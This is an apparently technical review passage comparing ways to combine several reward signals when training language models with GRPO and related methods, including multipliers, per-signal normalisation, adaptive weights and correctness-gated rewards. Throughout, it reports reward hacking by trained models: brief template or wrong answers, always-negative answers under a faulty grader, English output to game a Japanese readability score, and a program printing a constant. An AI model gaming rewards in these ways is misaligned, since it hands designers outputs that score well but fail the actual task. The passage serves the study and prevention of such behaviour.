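Max-min training can fail if the policy can't improve one of the signals. If a faulty readability checker gives every response zero, its score becomes the lowest signal and gets all the weight. All responses then earn the same reward, and the policy stops learning. With a constraint, the multiplier grows at every step while the policy falls short. A minimum brevity of 1.1 in the worked example would push λ up without limit and leave the policy writing only templates. Li, Ju and Shroff's proof excludes such cases by assuming that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin.

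Noise also affects the weights. In a batch of 64 responses with an average brevity of 0.6, the estimated average has a standard error of about 0.06, so a policy exactly at the threshold will often appear to be above or below it. A small learning rate averages out much of this error. Moskovitz and colleagues found that a network's early estimates of future reward were inaccurate enough to weight the rewards wrongly, so they used the rewards the policy actually received.

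They also kept their multipliers within a fixed range for stability. They used little momentum because it carries earlier updates forward, which kept weights high after the policy had met its targets. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found a similar delay when it reused their method. It attributed the delay to the smooth function that kept the multipliers between −1 and 1, and clipped them to that range instead.

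The scale of a signal affects how fast its multiplier changes. If the designer scores brevity out of ten and sets the minimum at 6, the solution has λ = 0.075 instead of 0.75. At the same learning rate, λ changes ten times as fast because each shortfall is ten times larger, and each unit of λ has ten times the effect on the policy. The pressure toward brevity therefore changes 100 times as fast, which can cause large swings. Dividing each signal by its typical spread would reduce the problem.

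A poorly chosen threshold can do as much damage as a poorly chosen weight. When Moskovitz and colleagues set their thresholds 10% too low, quality improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. When they set them 10% too high, training pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful, and quality fell. A small increase in a threshold can also cause an abrupt drop. In the worked example with the concise solution available, a minimum brevity of 0.90 allows a correctness of 0.55. Raising the minimum to 0.95 halves correctness to 0.275, because the policy can reach the extra brevity only by writing templates half the time.

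## Weights set by rules from training statistics

A Lagrange multiplier is still updated by gradient, but a designer can instead compute the weights from a formula. The formula uses statistics that training already produces, such as each signal's average score and how much that score varies between responses. The weights aren't chosen to maximise any objective, so nothing pulls them directly toward the signal with the higher score. But the policy affects the statistics, so the weights can still reach values the designer wouldn't choose.

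### Normalisation as hidden reweighting

GRPO adds up the signals and then divides by the spread (standard deviation) of the total within the group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, reverse the order. They subtract each signal's group mean, divide by that signal's own spread s_i, and only then add:

A = (R₁ − mean₁)/s₁ + … + (R_K − mean_K)/s_K.

Dividing by s_i has the same effect as a reward weight proportional to 1/s_i, recomputed for every prompt.

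Without normalisation, a signal with a wide spread dominates the GRPO advantage. Ichihara and colleagues prove that, for uncorrelated signals, each signal's correlation with the advantage is its spread divided by the spread of the total reward. Two signals with spreads of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98. After normalisation, both correlations are 0.71.

The table shows the effect in the worked example at p = 0.5, with large groups and equal weights.

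| Scoring of correctness | Mean | Spread | A correct response after normalisation | Correctness's share of the weight in a plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.3 | 0.458 | 1.53 | 0.50 |
| 0 or 10 | 3 | 4.58 | 1.53 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 added to each score | 0.8 | 0.458 | 1.53 | 0.50 |

GRPO already cancels the offset, so the gain is that the scale no longer matters.

GDPO normalises each signal in the same way, and the designer can then weight each normalised signal. A second normalisation, over the whole batch, stops the total from growing with the number of signals. Liu and colleagues designed the method to keep distinctions that GRPO loses. In a group of two responses, GDPO gives advantages of about ±1.41 for total rewards of 0 and 2, and about ±0.71 for total rewards of 0 and 1.

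Another of their examples works less well. Three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one signal and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. GDPO gives each signal non-zero advantages, but at equal weights the two sets are exact opposites and cancel when added.

Both methods did well in their own tests. Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, a Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs, written in English, scored 0.99 for readability. A separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the GRPO model to the untrained one 35.6% of the time, and the MO-GRPO model to the untrained one 68.8% of the time. These figures need some caution, because the judge also preferred the MO-GRPO version of a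 Qwen model 88.8% of the time, although training had barely changed either score.

Liu and colleagues ran tool-calling training five times and found that GDPO typically reached higher correctness and format rewards than GRPO. In their mathematics runs, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO.

### What normalisation leaves open

In the worked example, the designer's weights still decide the outcome after normalisation, which doesn't set priorities between the signals. With equal weights, the effective weight on correctness stays between 0.45 and 0.54 whatever the policy does. This is below 4/7, so training ends at the template. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the normalised signals, the effective weight stays between 0.77 and 0.82, and the policy learns to solve.

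Double counting also remains a problem. Suppose a designer adds a second brevity measure that always agrees with the first, and neither correlates with correctness. The MO-GRPO formula then gives a correlation with the advantage of 0.89 for each brevity measure and 0.45 for correctness.

A third problem is that GDPO amplifies noise. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a policy has nearly mastered a signal, the remaining differences between responses are mostly random. In its example with four responses, GDPO scales random differences of ±0.05 up to ±1.41, almost as large as the real differences on the other signal, so the wrong response ranks first.

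Published comparisons of GDPO with a plain sum under GRPO disagree sharply. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports two of the largest differences. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with fixed weights throughout. Rows from different studies aren't comparable.

| Study | Task and model | Plain sum, GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 37.53 | 52.54 |
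| Jiang and colleagues | Mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.99 | 13.41 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.26 | 14.69 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Tool use, Qwen2.5-3B | 51.02 | 52.73 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Tool use, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.38 | 60.13 |
| He and colleagues | Tool use, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.55 | 33.82 |
| He and colleagues | Tool use, Qwen2.5-3B | 36.27 | 35.58 |
| *JudgePanel* | Judging responses (RewardBench), Qwen3-14B | 87.45 | 89.74 |

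In the two collapsed runs, GDPO ended well below the untrained models, which scored 25.78 and 33.31, while almost every response met the length limit. Per-signal normalisation may not have caused the collapse, since Jiang and colleagues also ran a version that normalised each signal but left out the batch step, and it reached 38.75 and 45.42. However, Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed without the batch step, and MO-GRPO, which has no such step, can collapse too. Normalisation seems to help a little in many cases, but not to reliably prevent an easy signal from dominating.

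### Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection

Yuan and colleagues propose Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), which changes the weights during training. It addresses the collapse described earlier, in which accuracy fell under equal fixed weights while the combined reward rose. The length reward in that run was lenient, giving full marks up to 2,800 tokens when the limit was 3,000. But a short, tidy, wrong answer earned two points out of three, and such answers soon dominated. Once few groups contained a correct response, GRPO had little to relearn accuracy from.

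AMRP keeps a running average m_i of each signal's score, along with its spread s_i and the latest change in the average, Δ_i. It uses the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive and increases with x. With the settings for mathematics, the three factors are:

- Shortfall: S_i = softplus(5(m − m_i)), where m is the mean of all the signals' averages. It is large for a signal that scores below the others.
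- Volatility: V_i = 1 + s_i/m_i, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It is large for a signal whose scores vary a lot relative to their average.
- Progress: P_i = softplus(−5Δ_i). It is large for a signal whose score is falling, and small for one that is improving quickly.

The weight on each signal is proportional to S_i × V_i × P_i. Because the factors multiply, a signal gets a high weight mainly when several of them are high. A designer can prioritize some signals over others by multiplying each signal's product by its own constant.

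In the worked example at p = 0.5, with steady averages, the products give correctness a weight of 0.80, which happens to match the designer's choice. As the policy solves problems more often, correctness stops lagging and its weight falls. Training settles when the weight reaches 4/7, with the template at 33% of responses and correctness at 0.40. This result is close to the max-min solution and no better for a designer who mainly wants correct answers. With priorities of 0.8 and 0.2, the template share settles at 12%.

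The formula assumes that scores are on comparable scales. Adding 0.5 to every correctness score would cut the weight at p = 0.5 from 0.80 to 0.30.

Yuan and colleagues compared AMRP with two rules from DRBO, a dynamic weighting method published in 2025. DRBO-inverse gives more weight to signals with lower scores. DRBO-delta gives more weight to signals that have recently improved, the opposite of what AMRP's progress factor does. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct under GRPO, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

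| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| DRBO-inverse | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| DRBO-delta | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

### Which number to trust

AMRP has the best accuracy in the table and the worst mean of any trained model. Training with fixed weights lowered accuracy by 18 points compared with no training, but raised the mean by 29.

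The mean is the combined reward at equal weights, so it can't show whether equal weights were a good choice. Fixed-weight training optimized the mean and raised it. A designer who valued the three criteria equally should prefer the fixed-weight model to AMRP. If the designer gives accuracy some weight and splits the rest evenly between the other two criteria, AMRP beats the fixed-weight model once accuracy's weight exceeds about 0.51, and beats DRBO-delta once it exceeds about 0.73.

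Users of a mathematics model probably want answers that are both correct and readable. Separate averages for correctness and formatting only set limits on the share of answers that are both. On the MATH-500 benchmark, 86.6% of AMRP's answers were correct and 93.2% were well formatted, so at least 79.8% were both. Averaged over the three benchmarks, at least 39% of AMRP's answers were both, compared with at most 37.5% with fixed weights, so AMRP did better on this measure however the errors overlap. The averages don't show whether AMRP also did better than DRBO-delta, because DRBO-delta's share is between 47% and 51% and AMRP's could be anywhere from 39% to 61%.

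Yuan and colleagues don't use the same measure of success throughout. For answers with citations, they present a rise in the mean of correctness and citation quality, from 51.03 to 59.13 for Qwen, as evidence that AMRP works. Both components rose, which makes that result easier to accept. The Llama model's correctness on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions, jumped from 14.83 with fixed weights to 65.33, while no Qwen run exceeded 25. The same automatic checker produced both the training reward and this score, so someone should read the answers before trusting the jump. In open-ended chat, where the three signals already rose and fell together, the gains were about half a point.

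The evidence that the method improves on the untrained model in mathematics is also weaker than the evidence that it avoids collapse. The main results come from single runs, and 60.72 was the best score among the 12 settings in the sensitivity test. The other 11 settings scored between 54.45 and 59.09 and averaged 57.4, only slightly above the untrained model's 55.92. All 12 settings scored far above 37.53.

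Chance probably explains some of the ablation results too. Removing the progress factor cut accuracy to 57.12, although this factor barely changes the weights. When the running average falls by 0.01 in one step, the factor rises by less than 4%.

Yuan and colleagues report no fixed baseline that strongly favors accuracy. At step 40 of the collapsed run, the AMRP formula would have put roughly 96% of the weight on accuracy, but the only unequal fixed setting they report put half the weight there. That setting reached 45.92. Starting AMRP from the same weights gave 57.39, and keeping them as permanent priorities gave 60.19. A fixed weight of 0.8 or 0.9 on accuracy would have shown how much of the benefit came from adapting the weights and how much from giving accuracy more weight.

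### Rules for lagging signals and rules for informative ones

AMRP, DRBO-inverse and AdaReward (the rule in *JudgePanel*) favour signals that lag. SAW and DVAO are meant to favour informative signals, meaning those whose scores still differ between responses. DRBO-delta favours signals that are improving, so it fits neither group well.

The table compares them. The last two columns give the effective weight on the raw correctness score in the worked example, with equal priorities, large groups and statistics that keep pace with the policy.

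| Rule | What raises a weight | What lowers it | Weight on correctness at p = 0.5 | Template share where training settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-GRPO, GDPO | Narrow spread within the group | Wide spread | 0.52 | 100% |
| AMRP | Low average, high relative spread, falling score | High and steady average, recent gains | 0.80 | 33% |
| DRBO-inverse | Low average | High average | depends on the formula | depends on the formula |
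| DRBO-delta | Recent improvement | Little or no improvement | depends on the history | depends on the history |
| AdaReward | Average below its target | Average above its target | depends on the targets | depends on the targets |
| SAW (with GRPO) | Large spread relative to the average | Small spread relative to the average | 0.65 | 39% |
| DVAO | Wide spread within the group | Narrow spread | 0.50 | 100% |

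**AdaReward** updates each weight every five steps. It multiplies the weight by 1 + 0.5 × gap if the signal is below its target, or by 1 − 0.1 × excess if it is above, then smooths and limits the result. With a gap of 0.3, the weight on the correct verdict would rise from its starting value of 5 to its cap of 10 in about 35 steps. Weights fall much more slowly. The target for format is 0.99, so the excess is at most 0.01, and even perfect formatting lowers that weight by less than 0.1% per update. Format loses influence mainly because other weights grow. Adaptive weights raised accuracy on RewardBench from 89.74 to 91.33 with GDPO and from 87.45 to 89.98 with GRPO.

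SAW (He et al.) sets each weight in proportion to s_i/m_i, the signal's standard deviation divided by its average over the whole batch. For a yes-or-no signal that a fraction q of responses satisfy, this ratio is √((1 − q)/q), which falls as q rises. Among such signals, SAW therefore gives the most weight to the one with the lowest average, as a rule that favors lagging signals would.

SAW simplifies further when combined with GDPO, because GDPO divides by the spread and SAW multiplies by it. If the spread within groups matches the spread across the batch, the two cancel and the effective weight is 1/m_i. The policy then in effect maximises the product of the average scores. In the worked example, that product is highest when the policy uses the template 37.5% of the time, but with priorities of 0.8 and 0.2, the policy always solves.

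SAW can behave differently for graded signals. In the tool-calling runs, the correctness reward levelled off around step 25 to 30, its relative spread collapsed, and the weight moved to format. Format then improved sooner than under plain GRPO. Correctness had levelled off well short of mastery, since these models answered only about a third of the test cases correctly. Adding a constant to a signal also changes its relative spread, so He and colleagues first shift any signal that can be zero or negative by its lowest possible score. They acknowledge that a learned reward model may have no known minimum.

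SAW improved overall accuracy in tool use by only 0.08 to 1.04 points. Its main advantage is speed. It added less than 3% to the time per step, while the gradient-based rule of Lu and colleagues added about 160% to 190% and achieved similar accuracy.

**DVAO**, by Jiang and colleagues, normalises each signal as GDPO does, then weights it by its spread s_i times a preset weight w_i. Multiplying by s_i undoes the division by s_i, which leaves the ordinary weighted sum, minus its mean, divided by w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K. Within a group, DVAO therefore ranks responses exactly as GRPO does with the same preset weights, and scoring correctness out of ten instead of out of one would again make it count ten times as much.

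DVAO makes smaller updates than GRPO on prompts where the reward signals conflict. For example, if correctness has a weight of 0.8 and brevity 0.2, and a group contains one correct but long response and one wrong but brief response, GRPO gives advantages of ±0.71 and DVAO gives ±0.42. If one response is better on both signals, the two methods give the same advantages.

On mathematics with the four-billion-parameter model, DVAO reached 42.19% accuracy with 99.91% of answers within the length limit, compared with 38.99% and 96.39% for the plain sum. Both methods balance the signals within a group in the same way, so the improvement must come from the size of the updates or from chance.

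### How the rules fail

The rules that favor lagging signals can give most of the weight to a signal that can't improve. If a broken checker gives every response zero, the damage under GRPO is limited, because a constant score doesn't affect the advantages. A noisy checker does more damage. Suppose a third signal in the worked example passes 5% of responses at random. At p = 0.5, AMRP would give it about 79% of the weight and SAW about 65%. The noise wouldn't push the policy in any consistent direction, but it would obscure the signals that could.

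Neither rule can distinguish a useless checker from a sound one using only the average and spread of its scores. A useless checker that passes 5% of responses has the same average and spread as a sound checker on problems that the policy solves 5% of the time, though only the sound one deserves more weight. Improvement over time might distinguish them, and here DRBO-delta has an advantage because it withholds weight from a signal that never improves, but this also creates a feedback loop that favours whatever the policy learns fastest. In mathematics, DRBO-delta had higher accuracy than DRBO-inverse under GRPO and GDPO but lower accuracy under PPO, so the experiments don't establish which rule is better.

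A reward can also have a wide spread because it is noisy. Ichihara and colleagues tested this with 50 possible actions and three rewards based on the same underlying values, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. They also made the second reward partly oppose the first. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. DVAO weights rewards by their spread, so it would let the noisiest reward dominate again.

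Weights that respond to past scores can also oscillate. If the policy improves on a lagging signal faster than the signal's running average rises, the weight stays high for too long and then has to fall. AdaReward is more prone to this because its weights keep rising while a signal is below target, much as a multiplier does. SAW doesn't use past scores, so sampling noise moves its weights directly. With 64 responses and a true pass rate of 5%, chance typically moves the ratio s_i/m_i between about 3.5 and 6.5. Averaging and limits on the weights reduce these swings. Yuan and colleagues tried updating AMRP's weights every one, two, four or eight steps, and accuracy stayed between 58.33 and 60.72.

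A rule that raises the weight of a lagging signal could in principle reward a policy for keeping that signal low. This could happen under AdaReward because its weights don't have to sum to one. If a policy's verdict score stayed at 0.94, just under the target of 0.95, the weight would eventually reach 10 and the policy would receive 9.4 per response from that signal. A policy that scored a perfect 1 from the start would receive at most 5. Under DRBO-delta, a policy might gain by letting a score drop and then raising it again. In the worked example, a policy could gain much less under AMRP, because AMRP's weights have a fixed total and the extra weight goes to the signal that gives the least reward.

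An ordinary policy gradient doesn't reward a policy for moving a weight, and GDPO's normalisation removes the benefit of a larger total. Neither kind of steering should therefore arise unless something else rewards it, such as choosing between runs by their raw combined reward. No policy was reported to hold a signal down to increase its weight in the experiments described here, but they weren't set up to detect this.

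## Fixed weights and giving one reward priority

A designer can also keep the weights fixed. With the weight on correctness held at a = 0.8, there is no drift, and the policy in the worked example learns to solve the problem, or to write the concise solution if that is available.

But a fixed weight doesn't stop the policy from exploiting the sum, as Li and colleagues found in their mathematics runs. They also prove a theorem about when this happens.

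### Why equal treatment favours the easier signal

Their model has one prompt, two yes-or-no signals and three actions, one of which earns nothing. Two numbers describe the other two actions. The compatibility η is the probability that a response earns both signals. The main success rate ρ is the probability that an attempt at the main task succeeds when it does not earn both signals.

| Action | Both signals | Main only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
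|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary-favouring | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Main-favouring | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

The theorem covers every rule f, including the plain sum, that treats the signals symmetrically, never gives less reward for earning more of them, and gives more reward for earning one than for earning none. If η and ρ are both below 1, idealised GRPO ends at the auxiliary-favouring action from every starting policy, even one that strongly prefers the main task. "Idealised" means that each update equals its average over all the groups the policy might sample, without clipping or a penalty on the policy.

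The argument rests on comparing expected rewards. Both actions earn both signals equally often, so those cases cancel. In the remaining cases, the auxiliary-favouring action always earns one signal, and the main-favouring action does so only with probability ρ. The auxiliary-favouring action is therefore ahead by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0)).

With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and the average of the two signals as the reward, the actions earn 0.55 and 0.505. GRPO's normalisation preserves this ordering because a response's advantage never falls when its own reward rises. In a simulation with these numbers, a policy that began at 45% main-favouring and 5% auxiliary-favouring first improved at the main task, then switched to the auxiliary-favouring action, reaching 99% after 10,235 updates. With other values, this takes about a million updates, so a short run may not reach the end point the theorem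 predicts.

The assumption that both actions earn both signals equally often matters a lot, and the concise solution in the worked example breaks it. At equal weights, the concise solution earns 0.725 and the template earns 0.50, so the basic policy gradient favours the concise solution even on a plain sum. However, a policy that hardly ever writes the concise solution may take a long time to learn it.

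Ending at the auxiliary-favouring action is also not always hacking. If the designer cares only about the main reward, the loss is (1 − η)ρ, and the outcome counts as hacking whenever ρ is above zero. If the designer values the signals at w_P and w_A, it counts as hacking only when ρw_P > w_A. With w_P = 0.8 and w_A = 0.2, the success rate ρ must be above 0.25. On harder problems, a brief wrong answer is better under the designer's values, which may be a reason to reconsider them.

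The theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, which normalises each signal separately. In simulations with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO could stay with the main-favouring action once η exceeded about 0.18, depending on where it started.

### The takeover in language models

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen models on mathematics for 500 steps, with responses of at most 512 tokens. The auxiliary reward favored either brevity or a negative final answer. A negative answer is correct on only about 5% of the problems, and rewarding it simulates a faulty grader. The table gives pass@4, the share of held-out problems that a model solves in at least one of four attempts. The last row shows their remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG).

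| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Plain sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Smaller of the two signals | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Constraint with a multiplier | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
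| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| TAG | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

The constrained runs required at least half the responses to earn the auxiliary reward. Once the policy passed that target, the multiplier fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. In the brevity runs, the policy still never stopped using the template, so rewarding brevity even for a short time can do lasting damage.

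Using the smaller of the two signals as the reward also failed, even though a brief wrong answer then gets no reward. This is probably because a long correct answer gets none either. On the smaller model, a bare guess was right about 12% of the time, while only 4% of responses from the model trained only on correctness were both correct and brief, so guessing brought more reward.

The same thing happened with programs. With an extra reward for running in under 60 milliseconds, the 1.7B model trained on the plain sum solved 9.6% of the problems, compared with 32.5% after training on correctness alone. One of its programs printed a constant without reading the input. Two Llama models also collapsed under the negative-answer reward, from above 92% to about 8%.

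The brevity results are less uniform. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Qwen3-30B trained on the plain sum collapsed to the short template, then recovered and ended at a single-attempt accuracy of 0.579, compared with 0.708 when trained on correctness alone. Llama-3.1-8B trained on the plain sum learned to reason briefly, which kept its accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62. Before training, the 4B Qwen model averaged 497 tokens per response with a limit of 512, so it probably ran out of room on most problems and began training with very few correct answers. That limit may partly explain the severity of its collapse.

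### Why a smaller weight may not help

On the 1.7B model with the negative-answer reward, Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5. The smaller weights delayed the takeover, but every run ended with almost all answers negative and 2% to 3% of them correct.

The final scores suggest that these collapses have different causes. On the 1.7B model with brevity, the template averages 0.56 on an equally weighted sum and the correctness-only model 0.21, so training reached the policy with the higher combined reward. At weights of 0.9 and 0.1 with the negative-answer reward, GRPO collapsed to a policy that averages only 0.12 on its own combined reward, even though the correctness-only model would average 0.28.

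GRPO's normalisation can explain this. If no response in a group of eight is correct and only one earns the auxiliary reward, that response gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, whether the auxiliary weight is 0.5 or 0.001. Most groups look like this on problems that the policy rarely solves, so the weight the designer chose has no effect on the update from those groups.

The effect appears in a harder version of the worked example, where solving is correct only 30% of the time and, independently, brief 20% of the time. At a = 0.8, solve still averages 0.28 and template 0.20. But in a GRPO group with one solve response and one template response, the template scores higher 56% of the time and solve 30% of the time. Whenever the scores differ, the advantages are ±0.71, regardless of the size of the difference. Training therefore moves toward the template at every a between 0.5 and 1.

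In the two-signal model, the basic policy gradient is safe when the auxiliary weight is less than ρ times the main weight. For GRPO with groups of eight and no compatibility, any auxiliary weight below the main one is safe at ρ = 0.75 or more. At ρ = 0.3, the safe ratio of auxiliary to main weight is 0.21 or zero, depending on the starting policy. At ρ = 0.2 or less, Li and colleagues found no safe ratio down to 0.001, even from a policy that mostly chose the main task. A training set mixes easy and hard problems, so a single fixed weight would have to be safe for the hardest.

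They tested Dr.GRPO only on the plain sum, where it collapsed on both Qwen models. This variant doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it keeps the designer's weights intact, and testing it with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would have shown how much of the problem lies in the division. But removing the division has risks. When Liu and colleagues did so in tool-calling runs, the models never learned the required format.

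### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

TAG changes the form of the reward. One signal becomes the anchor, and the others count only when a response earns it. With the main reward R_P as the anchor and one auxiliary reward R_A, the training reward is

R = R_P(1 + λR_A)/(1 + λ),

where λ is a positive number that the designer chooses. At λ = 0.25, a correct long answer earns 0.8 and a correct brief one earns 1, exactly as under the designer's weights in the worked example. Only the payment for a wrong brief answer changes, from 0.2 to 0.

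The template is never correct, so its reward is now zero. Solving averages 0.504 if correctness and brevity are independent. The gate also works under GRPO. A template's reward is the lowest in its group, so its advantage is never positive. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the solving responses' advantages sum to at least zero, and any group that contains both a template and a correct answer moves the policy toward solving. This also holds on the harder problem.

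Li and colleagues prove that in their two-signal model, if ρ is above zero and η is below 1, idealised GRPO ends at the main-favouring action from every starting policy and for every positive λ. That action's expected reward is higher by (1 − η)ρ/(1 + λ), so learning is slow when the main task is very hard.

A gate would also make a learned weight much less dangerous. If training adjusted λ to raise the gated reward, λ would drift toward zero, because responses can't be both correct and brief more often than they are correct. The policy would lose its incentive for brevity but keep its incentive to be correct. This protection depends on scoring both signals between 0 and 1.

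With the brevity reward on Qwen3-4B, TAG reached a pass@4 of 0.581, compared with 0.220 for the plain sum. Compared with correctness-only training, TAG cut the average response length by 44% on the 4B model, from 310 tokens to 175, and by 33% on the 1.7B model. It also lowered pass@4 by 3 to 5 points, and single-attempt accuracy on the 4B model fell from 0.503 to 0.438.

Responses also became shorter when they earned no reward for brevity. On the 1.7B model, 39% of responses after TAG training were short and wrong, compared with about 7% after correctness-only training. The Llama models lost more accuracy in exchange for brevity, falling from 0.766 to 0.657 on the 3B model and 0.627 on the 8B model.

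The guarantee for every λ relies on the same assumption as the theorem about symmetric rules. As λ grows, a correct long answer earns less, and the reward approaches the smaller of the two signals, a rule that failed in the experiments. At λ = 4, a policy of bare guesses on the 1.7B model would earn an average reward of 0.12, compared with 0.10 for the correctness-only model. The model trained at λ = 4 still avoided the template, and accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 for λ from 0.25 to 4.

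Liu and colleagues had already tested a gate of this kind, rewarding a seven-billion-parameter model for staying within the length limit only when its answer was correct. Under plain GRPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%, but it also raised the share of over-long answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. Accuracy fell by about one point on three of the other four benchmarks. With GDPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, and 12.3% of answers were over the limit. The gate also restored the effect of the weights. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-long answers, whereas moderate cuts without the gate had almost no effect.

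### Choosing the anchor by drift

TAG can also choose the anchor automatically. For each signal, the designer trains a copy of the starting model on that signal alone for 300 steps, and the signal whose copy has moved least becomes the anchor. Each trial run uses about 7.5% as many responses as a main run.

The reverse KL divergence per token measures how far the trained copy has moved from the original model. The copy writes responses, and the divergence is the average logarithm of how much more probable each token is under the copy than under the original. Sampling from the copy reveals behaviour that the original almost never produced, which sampling from the original would miss. If 5% of the copy's responses are a new behaviour and the rest are unchanged, the divergence measured on the original's responses can't exceed 0.051, however strange the new behaviour is.

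In all eight comparisons on the Qwen models, correctness changed the model least, by a factor of 2.8 to 23. Li and colleagues reason that a signal is easy to exploit if training on it alone produces a behaviour the model hardly ever showed before.

But low drift can also mean that the model has little left to learn from a signal. A model that is already polite in 99% of its responses would barely move if trained on politeness, so politeness could become the anchor. A broken checker that gives every response the same score is worse, because all advantages are zero, the copy doesn't move at all, and the checker is chosen as the anchor. If it fails every response, every gated reward is zero and the policy learns nothing, and if it passes every response, the gate has no effect.

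Dividing drift by response length also affects which signal the rule selects. The brevity copy of Qwen3-4B drifted by 4.18 per token and the correctness copy by 1.01. If their responses were about as long as those in the main runs, 9 tokens for brevity and 310 for correctness, the total drift per response would be roughly 38 for brevity and 313 for correctness, and the rule would have selected brevity. Dividing by length therefore puts signals that shorten responses at a disadvantage, which happened to help here.

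The election has picked the right main reward only in settings where everyone already knew it was correctness. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with what the designer wants. A designer who knows the main reward can name it directly and use the trial runs to look for signals that push the model into odd behaviour.

### When the main reward is flawed, rare or graded

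A gate relies entirely on its anchor. Suppose the correctness checker in the worked example wrongly accepts some templates. Training on correctness alone favours the template once the checker accepts more than 60% of them. With the gate, this threshold falls to about 50% at λ = 0.25 and 36% at λ = 1, because accepted templates also receive the brevity bonus. With the fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it is 40%. A mild gate therefore tolerates more checker errors than the weighted sum, but fewer than training on correctness alone.

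If correct answers are very rare, the gate gives the policy little training signal. With a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no correct response, and all their gated rewards are zero. This is safer than teaching the policy the template, but it also prevents an auxiliary reward from guiding the policy toward its first successes. In one run on problems that Llama-3.2-3B initially solved 6% of the time, TAG reached an accuracy of 0.179, the plain sum, which collapsed, reached 0.172, and correctness alone reached 0.201. The difference between TAG and the plain sum is within the noise of about 0.02.

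A main reward that gives partial credit needs a different gate. In TAG's formula with λ = 1, a brief answer that is half right scores 0.5, higher than the 0.45 for a long answer that is 90% right. Liu and colleagues instead count the auxiliary reward only when the main reward reaches a threshold. For programs, they reward each test passed but give the length reward only if all the tests pass.

Another option is a smooth gate, which *What Broke & Why* describes for a search agent whose main reward is F₁, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap with a reference answer. The gate multiplies the sum of the auxiliary rewards by F₁ × sigmoid(F₁), and the result is added to F₁. The multiplier is 0 for a worthless answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one. A partly right answer still earns some auxiliary reward, so the agent can gain by trading accuracy for it. If penalties bring the auxiliary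 sum below about −1.37, a perfect answer has a negative total and scores below a worthless one, whose penalties are multiplied by 0.

### Pushing violations below the average

For creative writing, the most important requirement may be a set of hard constraints, such as a word limit, with quality as a graded score on top. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *RLMR*, use a reward model to score the writing and a second model to check whether a response meets every constraint. They then subtract a penalty δ from each response that fails, large enough to give it a negative advantage under GRPO. For n responses of which k fail, the penalty must be at least

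δ = (n × v + nγ − S)/(n − k),

where v is the highest score among the failing responses, S is the sum of all the scores, and γ sets how far below the mean the failing responses must end up.

In their example, three responses score 8, 8 and 3, only the second breaks a constraint, and γ is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4, so the scores become 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5. The violating response now has a negative advantage, but it still scores above the poor response that obeyed the constraints, so the method doesn't always rank compliant responses above violating ones. If every response breaks a constraint, the formula divides by zero, and the method drops the group.

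A fixed weight can be too small for the scores it has to outweigh. The penalty avoids this problem by adapting to each group. In the worked example, treating correctness as the constraint would give every template a negative advantage if the group contained a correct answer.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-32B. Linear weighting is an equal average of the two rewards after rescaling. WritingBench scores writing quality, and ComplexBench and IFEval measure, in per cent, how well a model follows instructions.

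| Training | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 74.78 | 83.36 |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 68.42 | 80.41 |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 83.94 | 82.77 |
| Linear weighting | 7.13 | 73.91 | 84.04 |
| RLMR without filtering groups | 7.34 | 77.83 | 87.14 |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.04 | 86.65 |

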